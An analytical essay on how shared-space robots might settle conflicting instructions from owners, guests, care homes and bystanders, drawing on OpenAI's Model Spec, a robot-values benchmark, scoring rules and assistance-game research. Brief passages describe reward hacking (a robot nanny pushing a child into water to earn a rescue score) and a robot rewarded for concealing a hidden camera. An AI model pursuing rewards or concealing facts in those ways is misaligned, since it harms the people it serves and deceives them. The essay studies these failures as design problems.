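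Exposed people have a strong claim to protection, but that doesn't always mean the robot should do what they want. A care home resident with dementia might ask the robot to unlock the door on a freezing night. She may be the most exposed person in the building, and obeying her could kill her. If the robot serves her interests instead of her wishes, someone has to decide what those interests are. That will usually be the care home that deployed the robot, so a rule meant to protect her from the home could give it more control over her.

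Lange's duty of good faith might prevent some of this. In one of his examples, a trustee invests competently and benefits the client, but still breaches this duty because her own ideology drives her choices. By the same reasoning, a care home could lock the door because the cold is dangerous, but not because the manager thinks old people belong in bed by eight. Erickson also wants a fiduciary agent to respect people's choices, for instance by giving them information about vaping even though it might harm them.

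Exposure can also be hard to rank. The resident can't leave, a care assistant may risk her job if she refuses to work with the robot, and a visitor doesn't know what it records. The most exposed person may also want something trivial while somebody else has an emergency. It therefore seems better to use exposure to decide how good a justification the deployer needs, requiring a stronger reason for a burden that is harder to escape.

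### What a deployer owes to bystanders

A friend who comes to dinner with Alex has no agreement with anyone about the robot, and usually couldn't enforce the maker's contract with the owner or the owner's contract with Alex. The duty of loyalty doesn't help the friend much either, because the friend has hardly met the robot and doesn't rely on it.

Agency law protects some outsiders, mostly people making a deal. Riedl and Desai explain that sellers need to know when an agent is acting for somebody else, so they can judge whether that person will pay. An agent who conceals the principal can become liable for the payment. They give the example of bots that reserve restaurant tables for resale. If nobody turns up, the restaurant has no customer to pursue.

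Alex's friend isn't buying or selling anything, so these rules don't apply directly, but the reason behind them still applies. People need to know whom an agent acts for to decide how to behave around it. If the friend knew the owner might watch the evening, they could speak carefully or suggest eating somewhere else.

A deployer's other duties to bystanders have to come from the duties people owe to strangers. A driver has to avoid hitting pedestrians even though they have no contract. Likewise, a deployer owes Alex's friend reasonable care for their safety and shouldn't secretly record them in a private place. The friend should also be able to find out what the robot is doing, who it works for and where to complain. Statutes impose some of these duties too.

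Under Aguirre and colleagues' criteria, an AI system should keep track of where data came from and respect the rights of whoever it came from. This gives some support to the view that Alex's consent alone wouldn't be enough for a video that also shows the friend.

None of this gives bystanders control over the robot. It doesn't have to bring the friend a glass of water. Someone who merely dislikes delivery robots can't demand that a company take them off the pavement, because if every passer-by had a veto, no robot could go anywhere. But people who step aside for a delivery robot every day can reasonably expect it to make room for them in return.

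### No fixed order beyond basic rights

A designer could also reject a fixed ranking. On this view, people have some rights that other people's goals may not override, such as physical safety, privacy in a bedroom and the right to refuse treatment. Following a fixed ranking would violate those rights whenever the top-ranked party wanted something incompatible with them. Once the robot respects them, most of the remaining disagreements are about matters such as when it mops, and the parties should negotiate these because no party has a good enough claim to get its way every time.

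Aguirre and colleagues' hard limits and Carnegie Council's proposed rule for doctors both fit this approach, although neither is a full defence of it. In the holiday house, the approach would rule out the hidden camera and leave the owner and Alex to agree on a time for mopping. Someone has to set the default, and the owner could still do so.

However, negotiation tends to favour people who have alternatives. The owner writes the listing and chooses the settings before Alex arrives. A resident who can't move out has little to bargain with, and Alex's friend isn't there when the others make their agreement. The robot could respect everyone's basic rights and still do what the deployer wants nearly every time. Requiring stronger reasons for burdens that people can't escape would reduce this imbalance. A care home could also let a relative or a residents' council negotiate for residents who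 can't do so themselves.

Basic rights can also conflict. A resident who often falls may want a camera that can alert staff, while her roommate doesn't want one near her bed. A pressure mat might detect falls without filming anyone. If the mat misses too many falls, the home has to offer one of the women another room or decide whether safety or privacy matters more in this case. It can't make that decision just by consulting a list of basic rights that includes both.

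## Ranking instructions: who may tell the robot what

A care home may need weeks to decide whether one woman's wish for a camera outweighs her roommate's wish for privacy, but the robot in their room has to respond within seconds when either of them gives it an instruction. The simplest way to prepare it is to rank in advance everyone who may instruct it. When two instructions conflict, the robot follows the one from the higher-ranked person. This method works with any ranking, whether designers put the deployer or the user first.

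### From a request to a decision

Suppose that Alex, the guest in the holiday house, tells the robot housekeeper to stay out of the bedroom. With a fixed order, the robot would deal with the request in four steps:

1. Identify the speaker and their role. Alex is the guest.
2. Look up whether a guest may decide this, and whether anybody with more authority has already decided otherwise.
3. Check the request against limits that nobody may lift, such as a ban on hurting people.
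4. Comply, refuse, or refer the request to a person.

Most disagreements turn on the second step. If the owner simply outranks the guest, an owner who has told the robot to clean every room will get the bedroom cleaned whatever Alex wants. A designer can avoid this by ranking people separately for each subject. Arnold and Scheutz mention a stock answer for a robot that gets incompatible commands from different people: "This is who I am authorized to follow on this issue." The robot can only give that answer if somebody has gone through the issues one by one. For the holiday house, the list might begin like this:

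| Issue | Who decides | If somebody else asks |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning products | The owner | The robot refuses and names the owner |
| Time of cleaning | The guest, within hours that the owner sets | It keeps to the guest's time |
| Entering the bedroom during a stay | The guest | It refuses, even if the owner asks |
| Secret recording | Nobody | It refuses |

A list like this protects Alex better than a single ranking, but it takes longer to write and will always have gaps. If Alex asks for something nobody thought of, such as keeping a neighbour's cat out of the kitchen, the robot needs a default, which the owner will probably have set too.

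### Where the steps break down

A robot may understand a command without identifying who gave it. *COMMET* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for household robots that treats a second person's command as a conflict with the robot's current task. The system turns overheard speech into text, represents the text as a list of numbers and compares it with stored examples. If the similarity to the closest example is above 0.88 (identical texts score 1), the system classifies the speech as another person trying to interact with the robot. This comparison uses only the wording, so it can't distinguish another person's interruption from similar words spoken by the main user.

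After detecting such a conflict, the robot can ignore the second person, stop to talk to them, switch to their task or ask the main user. A language model chooses based on how the main user wanted the robot to handle a set of sample conflicts and how urgent each one seemed. This puts the main user first. In one example, the robot has to put an apple in the sink while someone else is washing their hands there. If the user is in a hurry, Li and colleagues think the robot should tell that person, who has no say in the decision, to leave. In preliminary tests, the best version of the system classified 77% of conflicts correctly.

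Overlapping roles can make instructions hard to rank, even for a robot that recognises everybody. A daughter who buys a companion robot for her father is its deployer, but when she comes to lunch she is also a visitor. If she tells it not to bring him any more whisky, she may be changing a setting or just giving her opinion. The maker could remove this ambiguity by accepting a deployer's instructions only through an app, but the robot would then obey anyone with access to the account, which could include a former carer who is still logged in.

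A ranking of instructions does not help people who give none. Alex's dinner guest, for instance, may not realise that the robot takes requests. Only the limits in the third step protect such people.

Referring a request to a person has its own problems. In a care home at three in the morning, the only person on duty may be busy with somebody who has fallen. The person who answers may also be a party to the dispute. For example, an owner is unlikely to be impartial about whether the robot may film a guest.

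Finally, the highest-ranking person may not be the best informed. Arnold and Scheutz imagine a robot on a flood rescue team led by a member of the National Guard. The robot may have information that contradicts the team's reports, for instance about which area needs help first. The ranking puts the leader in charge but doesn't specify when the robot should interrupt her. If the robot obeys without telling her what it knows, she could send the team to the wrong area.

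### OpenAI's chain of command

Han and colleagues point out that models that interpret language and images increasingly plan what household robots do next. The ranking that an AI company trains into its model could therefore determine whose instructions a robot follows when people in a home disagree. OpenAI (2025), the company behind ChatGPT, publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. The document deals mainly with chatbots and software agents, so the robot examples in this table are hypothetical.

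| Level | Where the instructions come from | Example for a care home's robot |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules, which nobody can override | It must not help anyone commit a crime |
| System | OpenAI's other rules, which developers and users cannot override | It follows stricter rules with a visiting grandchild |
| Developer | The company that builds a product on the model | It talks only about life in the home |
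| User | Whoever uses the product | It reads a resident a story |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, which even context can override | It doesn't swear until a resident wants a realistic pirate |
| No authority | Quoted text, images, files and results from other software | It sees a poster that says "No robots", which is information and not an order |

This is the order in the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to the order.

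The order has no separate level for a robot's deployer. OpenAI uses "developer" to mean a customer who builds on its models, which for a care robot would usually be the robot's maker. A care home's authority therefore depends on how the maker passes on the home's wishes. The home outranks its residents if the maker copies the home's settings into the developer's message, but a manager who speaks to the robot directly may be just another user.

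The application labels every message with a role, and the model relies on that label instead of working out who is speaking. If the robot's maker labels all speech in the lounge as user messages, the model treats anyone who speaks there as a user.

When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. This makes sense if one person has changed their mind. But if two residents share a robot that treats both as users, whoever spoke last gets their way. For example, a resident who wants the television off only has to repeat her request after her roommate asks for it to be on.

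OpenAI gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will lose business in an open market. A customer who dislikes a shop's chatbot can close it and go elsewhere. Alex can't cancel the booking, and few residents would move out of a care home over its robot's settings, so competition protects them much less.

### What a developer can restrict, and what it cannot remove

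In OpenAI's examples, developers stop a shop's assistant from bringing up other shops and a recipe app's assistant from discussing sport. They also have a maths tutor keep giving a pupil hints even after the pupil orders it to solve the problem. The tutor holds back help for the pupil's benefit, much like the therapist's vehicle that Arnold and Scheutz describe, while the shop's restriction mainly benefits the shop. OpenAI's ranking treats the two restrictions alike because both come from a developer. Under this ranking, a shop could presumably also have its robot bring up the extended warranty. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own, but a shop may still instruct a model to promote the shop's products.

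OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a fairly small set of hard rules and a larger set of defaults. Under the hard rules, a model must refuse to help with illegal activities, must not encourage self-harm and must not give out people's private information. It should also warn anyone in immediate danger. It may not draw users into a relationship that weakens their wish for human company, an important limit for a companion robot whose maker profits from attachment.

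Other protections are defaults that a developer can explicitly switch off, including the rule against gratuitous abuse and the guidance on supporting people who talk about their mental health. Under this order alone, a care home could make its robot curt but couldn't have it encourage self-harm.

The rules on secrecy are the most relevant to the holiday house. Models may usually tell users what they can do and which tools they have, so a robot could normally answer a question about its camera. But if a developer marks information as confidential, the model should neither confirm nor deny it. It should normally refuse to answer rather than lie, although OpenAI allows a lie as a last resort if even a refusal would reveal the secret. If Alex asks whether the robot is recording and it replies that it can't discuss that, Alex will probably guess the truth, but Alex has to think to ask first.

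Where secret filming is illegal, the model should refuse to take part, since a developer can't lift the rule against helping with illegal activities. But the model may never get the chance to refuse, because the owner can switch on recording in an app and the camera's own software can store the video without notifying the language model. The robot could then film Alex even if everything it says complies with the Model Spec.

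Under the Model Spec, people who are neither developers nor users have no authority, but OpenAI wants its models to consider their likely preferences when interpreting an instruction and to choose methods that cause them little disruption. Alex's dinner guest couldn't order the robot out of the dining room, but a robot that followed this advice would probably clean the kitchen first.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an essay about an earlier version, accepts that some fixed chain of command is desirable. It mainly objects that OpenAI's examples are too easy, because several reasons support the same answer in each. Harder examples would show the limits more clearly. In one, an owner might want to film guests, partly for their own safety, and ask the robot not to mention it.

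Han and colleagues cite 2025 work by Sermanet and others, who generated "robot constitutions", or sets of rules for robots, along with tests of whether a robot's actions are unsafe. Such rules can exclude dangerous requests, but when two people make safe requests that conflict, the robot also needs a rule for whose request takes priority.

### Whether the robot follows the winning instruction

A ranking is of little use if the robot ignores the highest-ranked instruction. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. The RobotValues benchmark by Han and colleagues tests a related problem in ten other models that roboticists use.

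Each model received a picture of a household scene and a description of what the robot was doing, then chose the next action from a list. In one scene, the robot is clearing out a storage area to make room for shelves when it comes across a woman absorbed in a box of mementos. The models first had to choose the action that seemed most appropriate. They received each scene five times, with the actions in a different order each time, because the order can affect a model's choice.

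The researchers summarised these choices with Bradley-Terry scores, which use the choices between pairs to place all the values on a single scale. In the usual form, if one value has a score of *a* and another has a score of *b*, the estimated chance that the model chooses the first is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A value with three times the score of another would be chosen three times out of four. Safety and accommodation (fitting in with people's routines) scored consistently high. Privacy scored lower in several models.

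The researchers then told the models which value to put first. The models picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time when this value matched their earlier choice, but only 13% to 25% of the time when it conflicted with that choice. Choosing at random would have succeeded about 20% of the time.

One reason was that the models often misidentified which value an action served. But even when they identified it correctly, they followed the conflicting instruction only 16% to 29% of the time.

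These failures would affect some people more than others. A care home that tells its robot to put safety first is asking for something the models tend to do anyway. A guest who asks it to put privacy first is more likely to be asking for a change, and might not get it, even with the final say over the bedroom, because the model's training can in effect override the guest's instruction.

Further training on part of the benchmark raised the success rate of one of the smaller models with conflicting instructions from 18% to 78% on scenes it hadn't seen. A maker could train a model this way, but a guest can't, and most deployers probably can't either. Because the trained model still failed about one time in five, a lens cover or a closed door would be safer than an instruction for keeping a robot from filming in a bathroom.

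The results aren't reliable estimates of how often real robots would fail. Language models wrote the scenes and an image generator drew them. The researchers checked 16,000 scenes for realism and other problems and kept just over half, but even a realistic picture can't show how an actual resident would react. A real robot could also wait, look again or ask. "Put privacy first" is vaguer than most household instructions, so a model that fails at it might still obey "stay out of the bedroom". Most of the models were small, with two to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger ones may follow instructions better.

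The benchmark is least informative about disputes between people. The researchers didn't vary who gave the instruction, so the results don't show whether a model would obey an owner more readily than a guest. Only one person is visible in 61% of the pictures.

### How a robot can refuse

A robot that ranks instructions in a fixed order will have to refuse some people's commands. Arnold and Scheutz cite research by Briggs and Scheutz on robots that protest against a command or display distress. A robot that seems upset might well make people reconsider, but feigned distress is a superficial state deception. A robot can avoid the problem by explaining why it is refusing.

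When the robot refuses an instruction, its explanation should tell people what they can do next. If Alex lacks the authority to change the cleaning products, the robot can suggest asking the owner. If the owner wants it to film in secret and nobody may authorise that, it should say that asking somebody else won't help. If it refuses because it can't climb stairs, it should say so, or Alex may waste time looking for a setting to change.

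OpenAI's rules allow only part of this. In one example, a developer permits only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and give the distance in kilometres, so the user at least learns that there is a restriction. But under the same rules, models should avoid referring to the chain of command or hinting at instructions the user can't see. This makes sense for a company that wants to keep its prompts private, but in a shared house it would make it hard for the robot to say whom it is authorised to follow. A guest who hears only "I can't do that" doesn't learn that calling the owner might change the answer.

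OpenAI wants its model to do nothing when two root-level principles conflict. That is usually harmless in a chatbot, but a robot that is helping a resident out of a chair can't safely stop halfway. The robot's maker has to work out a safe way for it to stop during each task.

A robot that may refuse an order isn't necessarily allowed to act against the person who gave it. OpenAI doesn't want its models to enforce laws or morality on their own initiative, for example by whistleblowing. In one of its examples, a user is worried about somebody hanging around outside their home at night. The model should advise the user to call the emergency services, but it shouldn't contact the police itself. Under these rules, a care robot could refuse a manager's order to record that a resident had eaten lunch when she hadn't, but it couldn't report the manager to an inspector unless its instructions provided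 for that.

### The resident who wants to talk in private

Arnold and Scheutz's senior-centre scenario is harder because everybody in it wants something reasonable. A robot works in the common area, where it brings residents food, books and blankets and keeps them company. One resident has started talking to it at length about their life and relies on it to remember earlier conversations. The staff have noticed the resident's mood has improved. They depend on the robot to enforce the centre's rules in the common area and to report obvious physical distress or erratic behaviour.

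Lately the resident has been bringing sugary food, which their family and medical providers have asked the centre not to provide to them. Other residents have noticed, and some want more time with the robot. One evening, the resident asks the robot to stay past the usual hours to discuss something about their health and treatment. They want the conversation kept private because they feel only the robot will listen, not their family or doctors.

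| What the robot has to decide | Deployer first | User first |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to stay late | It leaves when the common area closes | It stays |
| Whether to keep the secret | It reports anything the staff have asked to hear about | It tells nobody |
| What to do about the food | It objects if the centre has made the family's request a rule | It lets the resident eat |
| Who gets its time | The centre sets a timetable | The residents rank equally, so the order gives no answer |

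Suppose the resident confides that they have stopped taking a tablet because it makes them dizzy. If the deployer's instructions rank first, the robot has to guess whether this counts as physical distress. If it tells the staff, a nurse can check the medication, which may prevent a fall. But the resident will probably find out and stop confiding in the robot. The staff would then hear less, and the resident would lose conversations that seemed to be doing them good.

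If the user ranks first, the robot says nothing. The resident can still trust it and confide in it, but nobody who could adjust the treatment knows about the tablet. If the resident collapses, the staff could fairly object that the robot was supposed to report distress. This ranking may not even serve the resident, who wants privacy but presumably also wants to stop feeling dizzy.

The food is a different problem because the family may have no authority under either ranking. They are neither the deployer nor users, so their request counts only if the centre adopts it. Even if the centre's instructions rank first, it would need a better reason than the family's wishes to override an adult who understands the risk. It could reasonably tell the robot not to fetch sweets for this resident, but having the robot scold the resident in front of the others would be much harder to justify.

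Arnold and Scheutz suggest that the robot might do better to state the limits of its confidentiality, even if this disappoints the resident. The warning is useful only if it comes before the resident confides in the robot. The robot could say, "If you tell me something that sounds dangerous to your health, I'll tell the nurse. I won't tell your family. Do you still want to talk?"

If the deployer ranks first, the warning makes later reporting fairer, because the resident can decide what to reveal and is less likely to feel betrayed if the nurse comes to ask about the tablet. If the user ranks first, the warning allows the robot an exception for danger, which the resident has heard about and can accept by continuing. The two rankings would still give different results for the sweets and the closing time, but much the same result for the tablet.

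The warning may lead the resident to say nothing, and then nobody learns about the tablet. The robot should therefore also offer to arrange a talk with a person, perhaps a doctor the resident hasn't fallen out with. OpenAI's rule on human relationships supports this offer, because a robot shouldn't encourage somebody to believe that it is the only one who listens.

The centre must also make sure the warning is true. Somebody has to decide what counts as dangerous, and the robot has to apply that decision reliably. The RobotValues results give some reason to doubt that it would. If staff can read the stored conversations, a promise that only dangerous things reach the nurse is false, however discreet the robot is. Arnold and Scheutz distinguish listening that retains what a person says from listening that leaves no record. The centre could offer both, although this resident values the robot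 partly because it remembers.

By the evening of the request, the resident has been confiding in the robot for some time. The centre should have had the robot give the warning before the first of those conversations and repeat it now and then, especially to people who forget. Because the centre didn't, the robot also needs to explain what has happened to everything the resident has told it so far.

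## Weighing goals against each other, and who sets the weights

A robot that ranks instructions by who gives them obeys the higher-ranked person even when that person hardly cares and someone else has a lot at stake. A designer can avoid this by scoring how well each option serves each party and combining the scores. A resident's urgent need to talk could then outweigh the senior centre's wish to close its common area on time, even though the centre has more authority.

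### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose the owner of the holiday house is choosing between three settings for the robot. It can film secretly while it cleans, film only the entrance and tell guests about it, or not film at all. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means the option is better for that party.

| Option | Owner's score | Guest's score | Weighted sum | Lower of the two scores |
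|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film secretly | 10 | -12 | 22*w* - 12 | -12 |
| Film the entrance openly | 7 | -2 | 9*w* - 2 | -2 |
| Do not film | 0 | 3 | 3 - 3*w* | 0 |

In a weighted sum, the designer gives the owner a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and the guest the remaining 1 - *w*, and the robot chooses the option with the highest total. Open filming scores 7*w* - 2(1 - *w*), or 9*w* - 2. It ties with not filming at *w* = 5/12 (about 0.42) and with secret filming at *w* = 10/13 (about 0.77). The robot therefore doesn't film when *w* is below 5/12, films openly when *w* is between 5/12 and 10/13, and films secretly when *w* is above 10/13. Secret filming wins only if the owner counts more than three times as much as the guest.

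A fixed order that always puts the owner first has the same effect as setting *w* to 1. The household robot that Li and colleagues describe comes close to giving its main user this priority.

A designer who wants to protect the worst-off party can use maximin. Under this rule, the robot finds the lowest score that anyone gets from each option, then picks the option where that score is highest. The lowest scores here are -12, -2 and 0, so the robot doesn't film.

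Maximin needs no weight, but it depends on where each person's scale starts. Suppose the owner sees an unprotected house as a loss and subtracts 5 from every score, giving 5, 2 and -5. The owner's preferences are as strong as before, and the weighted sum leads to the same choices. Maximin now picks open filming, because not filming leaves the owner at -5. The rule also ignores how much the better-off party could gain. With the original scores, the robot wouldn't film the entrance even if filming it were worth 1,000 to the owner.

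With a rights constraint, the designer removes some options before scoring the rest. If guests have a right not to be secretly filmed where they sleep, the owner gets only the entrance camera, even if the owner's goals carry all the weight. A very low score protects the guest less reliably, because a large enough gain can outweigh it. If secret filming were worth 20 to the owner instead of 10, it would win at equal weights, whereas a constraint would exclude it however much the owner valued it. Most people would probably still allow an exception to prevent a catastrophe.

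The constraint doesn't determine whether the robot should film the entrance, so the designer still needs a rule for choosing among the options it allows. Combining a few constraints with a weighted sum seems the most sensible approach for a shared house, because the guest keeps some protection whatever the weights are and the owner's wishes still count.

### Weighing reasons

In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) propose a robot that weighs people's arguments instead of relying on a single score, which doesn't show why somebody likes or dislikes an option. Their example robot tests older adults for frailty and has to make decisions such as whether to repeat a physical test when the caregiver and the person taking it disagree.

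Each argument and each option starts with a base score between 0 and 1. For each option, the robot calculates *E*, the total strength of the arguments in favour minus the total strength of those against. The option's score then moves towards 1 if *E* is positive or towards 0 if *E* is negative, covering a fraction *E*²/(1 + *E*²) of the remaining distance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "repeat the test" and "stop" both start at 0.5. The older adult doesn't feel safe, which counts as an argument of strength 0.8 against repeating and for stopping. The caregiver thinks the first result was unreliable, which counts as an argument of strength 0.6 the other way. Repeating ends up at 0.48 and stopping at 0.52, so the robot stops. If the caregiver's argument had a strength of 0.9, repeating would narrowly win. If the robot then detected a risk of falling and added it as an argument of strength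 0.5 for stopping, the scores would be 0.43 and 0.57, and the robot would stop.

The robot can explain such a decision by naming the arguments behind it, and it can take in new arguments without retraining. But the example shows how much the decision depends on the base scores. These can reflect users' feedback, and a group of experts can agree on arguments about observations such as the risk of falling. Civit and colleagues prove that, in nearly all cases, adding an argument for one option increases its lead over the other. This is reasonable if the argument is new, but a caregiver who can put the same worry in five ways may get an advantage over a resident who says only "I'm scared", so someone has to decide when two arguments are the same.

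### Scoring only what people feel

The guest's score of -12 for secret filming is based on the assumption that being filmed is bad for Alex, whether or not Alex knows about it. If the designer scores only what people feel, the guest's score for secret filming rises to 3, because an unaware guest is as happy as one in a house without a camera. The weighted sum for secret filming is then 10*w* + 3(1 - *w*), or 7*w* + 3, which is higher than the sum for not filming by 10*w* and the sum for open filming by 5 - 2*w*. Secret filming therefore wins at every weight above zero. It also wins under maximin, because its lower score is now 3, and only the rights constraint still rules it out.

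A robot that maximises felt satisfaction is therefore rewarded for hiding things from people. Telling Alex about the hidden camera would lower Alex's score by 15 points without raising the owner's.

The risk of discovery may not be enough to change this. Suppose Alex's score falls to -12 if Alex finds the camera, while the owner's stays at 10. At equal weights, secret filming still wins unless the chance of discovery is above 8/15, or about 53%. The robot could also raise its expected total by hiding the lens better.

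A designer could accidentally build this mistake into a robot, because people's reactions are much easier for it to observe than their interests. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) presents software for a household robot that moves objects to where the user will need them, without waiting for instructions. The robot learns partly from whether the user builds on its actions or undoes them. This makes sense for a cereal bowl, because somebody who finds it in the wrong place will move it. But if a robot learned about filming the same way, it would treat Alex's silence about a hidden camera as acceptance.

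The usual reply is that people have interests beyond what they experience. Alex wants not to be filmed, which is different from wanting to feel that no one is filming. People who discover years later that a landlord filmed them are upset about the filming itself, and their reaction is hard to understand if the filming did them no harm until they found out.

Someone who counts only feelings could answer that guests are harmed only when they discover the filming. They could still oppose secret filming as a general practice, because once travellers hear about it, guests everywhere have reason to feel uneasy, even those nobody films. But this objection doesn't apply to an owner who keeps the secret perfectly. Most readers in the original experiment condemned the filming even though Alex never learns of it, so a robot built to count only feelings would probably act in ways many people reject.

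A more acceptable approach is to use the score people would give if they knew the relevant facts. Nobody can ask Alex about a secret camera without revealing it, so the designer would have to ask other people who stay in rented houses. For Maria, carers would do better to rely on anything she said about such lies earlier in her illness.

### Scoring how the robot got there

Even a score that includes unfelt harm can leave out how an outcome came about. *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) describes an imaginary robot nanny that gets a high score for saving a child from drowning and a small penalty if the child is wet. If the robot is confident that it can rescue the child, it scores highest by pushing the child into a lake and then carrying out the rescue.

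In their numerical version, a baby in the water scores -0.2 and a rescued baby scores 0.5. Averaging the scores doesn't solve the problem, because one rescue averages 0.15 and so does a rescue followed by a push and another rescue. Yun and colleagues therefore try formulas that take blame into account. One of them gives 0 to the single rescue and -0.1 to the longer sequence, so the robot no longer gains by pushing the baby back in. But none of the formulas they consider has all the properties they want.

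If a robot in the holiday house films Alex and later deletes the video, the final state may be the same as if it had never filmed him. A designer who scores only the final state would then give both robots the same score. To count the filming against the robot, the designer also has to score what it did during the stay.

### Why people might misreport what they want

So far the owner and guest have scored honestly, but people who know how the robot will use their scores have a reason to exaggerate. With equal weights and honest scores, the robot films openly. If the guest doubles their own scores, to -24, -4 and 6, it doesn't film. If the guest is honest but the owner multiplies their own scores by four, it films secretly.

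The designer could convert everyone's scores to a scale from 0 to 1, so that claiming to care more about everything has no effect. But the guest could still claim to hate an entrance camera as much as a hidden one. With a weight of 0.45 on the owner, this lie would change the result from open filming to no filming.

Researchers study this problem with assistance games, models in which a robot helps someone whose preferences it doesn't fully know at first. With one person, both sides benefit if the robot learns what that person wants. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to one robot and several people with different preferences. The robot tries to do what is best for the group, which in the paper mostly means the highest total benefit across its members, while each person tries to get the best result for themselves.

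In the main version, the robot watches how each person carries out a task, infers what that person values, and then acts on behalf of everyone. People can mislead the robot by acting as if they like or dislike something more than they do. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly work out the most effective way to do this against a common type of learning method, so designers can't rely on such deception being too hard to plan.

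An earlier version, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), includes a small simulation with two people. The second person did best by being honest when the first had fairly similar preferences, but could gain by misleading the robot when the first wanted something quite different. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but it would be unfortunate if people had the most reason to mislead the robot when they disagreed most.

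### Gibbard's theorem

A cleverer procedure can't remove the temptation completely. Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that if a procedure always makes it safe for people to ignore what others report, then either one person decides or only two outcomes are possible. If the procedure involves chance, it can also be a lottery between procedures of these kinds. Any other procedure will sometimes reward people for adjusting their reports to what they expect others to report.

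The holiday house has three options, so the theorem applies if the owner and the guest may have any preferences about them. The designer could remove any incentive to lie about preferences by letting the owner decide alone, but the guest would have no say. Dropping an option would also work, but if that option were the entrance camera, the owner and the guest would lose their compromise.

Economists have found exceptions, for instance when people's preferences follow a restricted pattern or when people can pay, as in an auction. A care home could in theory make residents bid for the robot's time. But willingness to pay is a poor measure of need when some people have much more money than others. Fickinger and colleagues raise this problem about voting systems in which people pay for influence.

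The same problem arises when companies train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if nobody who supplies these judgements can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. It also defines a weaker standard that allows a small gain.

### When people's own work reveals what they want

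Fickinger and colleagues propose a way around the theorem for cases where people benefit from the work the robot watches them do. If a resident who likes her cup on the left puts it on the right to mislead the robot, she has to drink her own tea with the cup on the right. They call an arrangement "collegial" if people get enough of what they want through their own actions. People in such an arrangement lose more than they gain by misleading the robot.

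The paper uses β for how much people care about the results of their own work compared with the robot's. If all scores are whole numbers from 0 to some maximum *M*, honesty is always best when β is greater than *M*. This condition is demanding, because with a maximum of 10, people would have to care more than ten times as much about their own work as about what the robot does afterwards.

Smaller values of β can still reduce the incentive to vote strategically. In an example with three voters and three options, a voter could have reason to do so for one third of all possible preferences when β is 0, and for one ninth when β is 1.

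The paper uses Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, as a real example of manipulation. In 2016, pranksters took less than a day to teach Tay to mix racist remarks into its tweets. The paper argues that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks would have had consequences for them.

But this method can't settle the dispute over filming. The owner chooses a setting and does no work that the robot could learn from. The guest's behaviour is even less useful, because somebody who doesn't know about a camera will walk around half-dressed. A robot that learned only from behaviour would probably infer that Alex doesn't mind being filmed. A resident who can't get out of bed also has few chances to show what she wants through her own work.

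A robot that learns by watching people can also miss a good compromise. In one of the paper's examples, one person scores three options 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other scores them 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, but neither person would choose it when acting alone. Likewise, in the entrance camera example, the owner would rather film secretly and the guest would rather have no camera, but open filming has the highest total when both are weighted equally.

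In one remedy from the paper, the robot lets people choose repeatedly but rewards each choice only once per person, so they also reveal their second and third choices. This works in a simplified model, but Fickinger and colleagues regard the wider problem of manipulation as open.

Newer work on household robots can still leave these conflicts aside. Patel and Chernova's framework, published in September 2026, assumes a single user. The robot tries to maximise the value of the goals achieved for that user, minus the effort involved. The basic model includes other people only as influences on what the user wants, much like hunger or tiredness.

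In an appendix, Patel and Chernova say they expect that a robot serving several people would need "some hierarchy of control or ownership" when members of a household disagree, which would again be a fixed ranking. They also recognise that relatives, caregivers and doctors may want to limit what the robot does. They call choosing between a caregiver's or doctor's values and the user's own preferences "a genuine ethical problem" and do not resolve it.

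### Where the weights come from

Even with honest scores, somebody has to choose *w*. No measurement of the robot or the house can determine it, because *w* is how much one person's interests should count against another's. If nobody discusses it, the maker will choose it through the default settings, or the owner will choose it in the app.

Equal weights are a natural starting point, because someone who was as likely to be the guest as the owner would have reason to choose them. A very cautious person might prefer maximin, which picks the option with the best outcome for whoever ends up worse off. But equal weights are fair only if a one-point gain matters as much to one party as to the other, and nobody can check that directly.

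The earlier version by Fickinger and colleagues simplifies one of its models by assuming that everyone's scores add up to the same total. This prevents people from gaining influence by using bigger numbers, but it also means that a guest who is terrified of cameras counts no more than one who barely notices them. The choice of scale therefore partly determines how much weight each person gets.

The result also depends on whom the designer counts. Suppose that Alex's friend comes to dinner and has the same scores as Alex. If all three people have equal weight, not filming averages 2 and open filming averages 1, so the robot leaves the entrance camera off. If the designer forgets the friend, the robot films the entrance. Open filming would also win if the designer weighted the two roles equally instead of the three people, giving the owner half the weight and dividing the rest between the people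 on camera.

### Finding the people the robot affects

Batya Friedman, David Hendry and other researchers developed value sensitive design, a method for finding people like Alex's friend before a product is finished. Designers list a technology's users and the other people it will affect, and consider what each group might value. They study these people through interviews, surveys or observation, and examine which technical features would support or harm those values. They usually go back and forth between these steps, since an interview may reveal a group they had missed.

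For the holiday house, the list would include owners, guests, visitors, neighbours near the entrance, and the cleaners whose work the robot might take over. Talking to them could reveal better options as well as better scores. A guest might suggest a door sensor that records when somebody comes in without taking pictures. If it scored 6 for the owner and 2 for the guest, it would be the best option at every weight between 1/7 and 7/9, and under maximin too. People who disagreed about how much the owner should count could still agree on the sensor. Finding such options may be the most useful result of consultation, because it makes the choice of weights matter less.

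Leaving out an option can do the opposite. With a weight of 0.65 on the owner, open filming wins among the original three options. If the owner offers only secret filming or none, secret filming wins, even though the weight and scores haven't changed. Whoever lists the options therefore has some of the power that seems to belong to whoever sets the weights.

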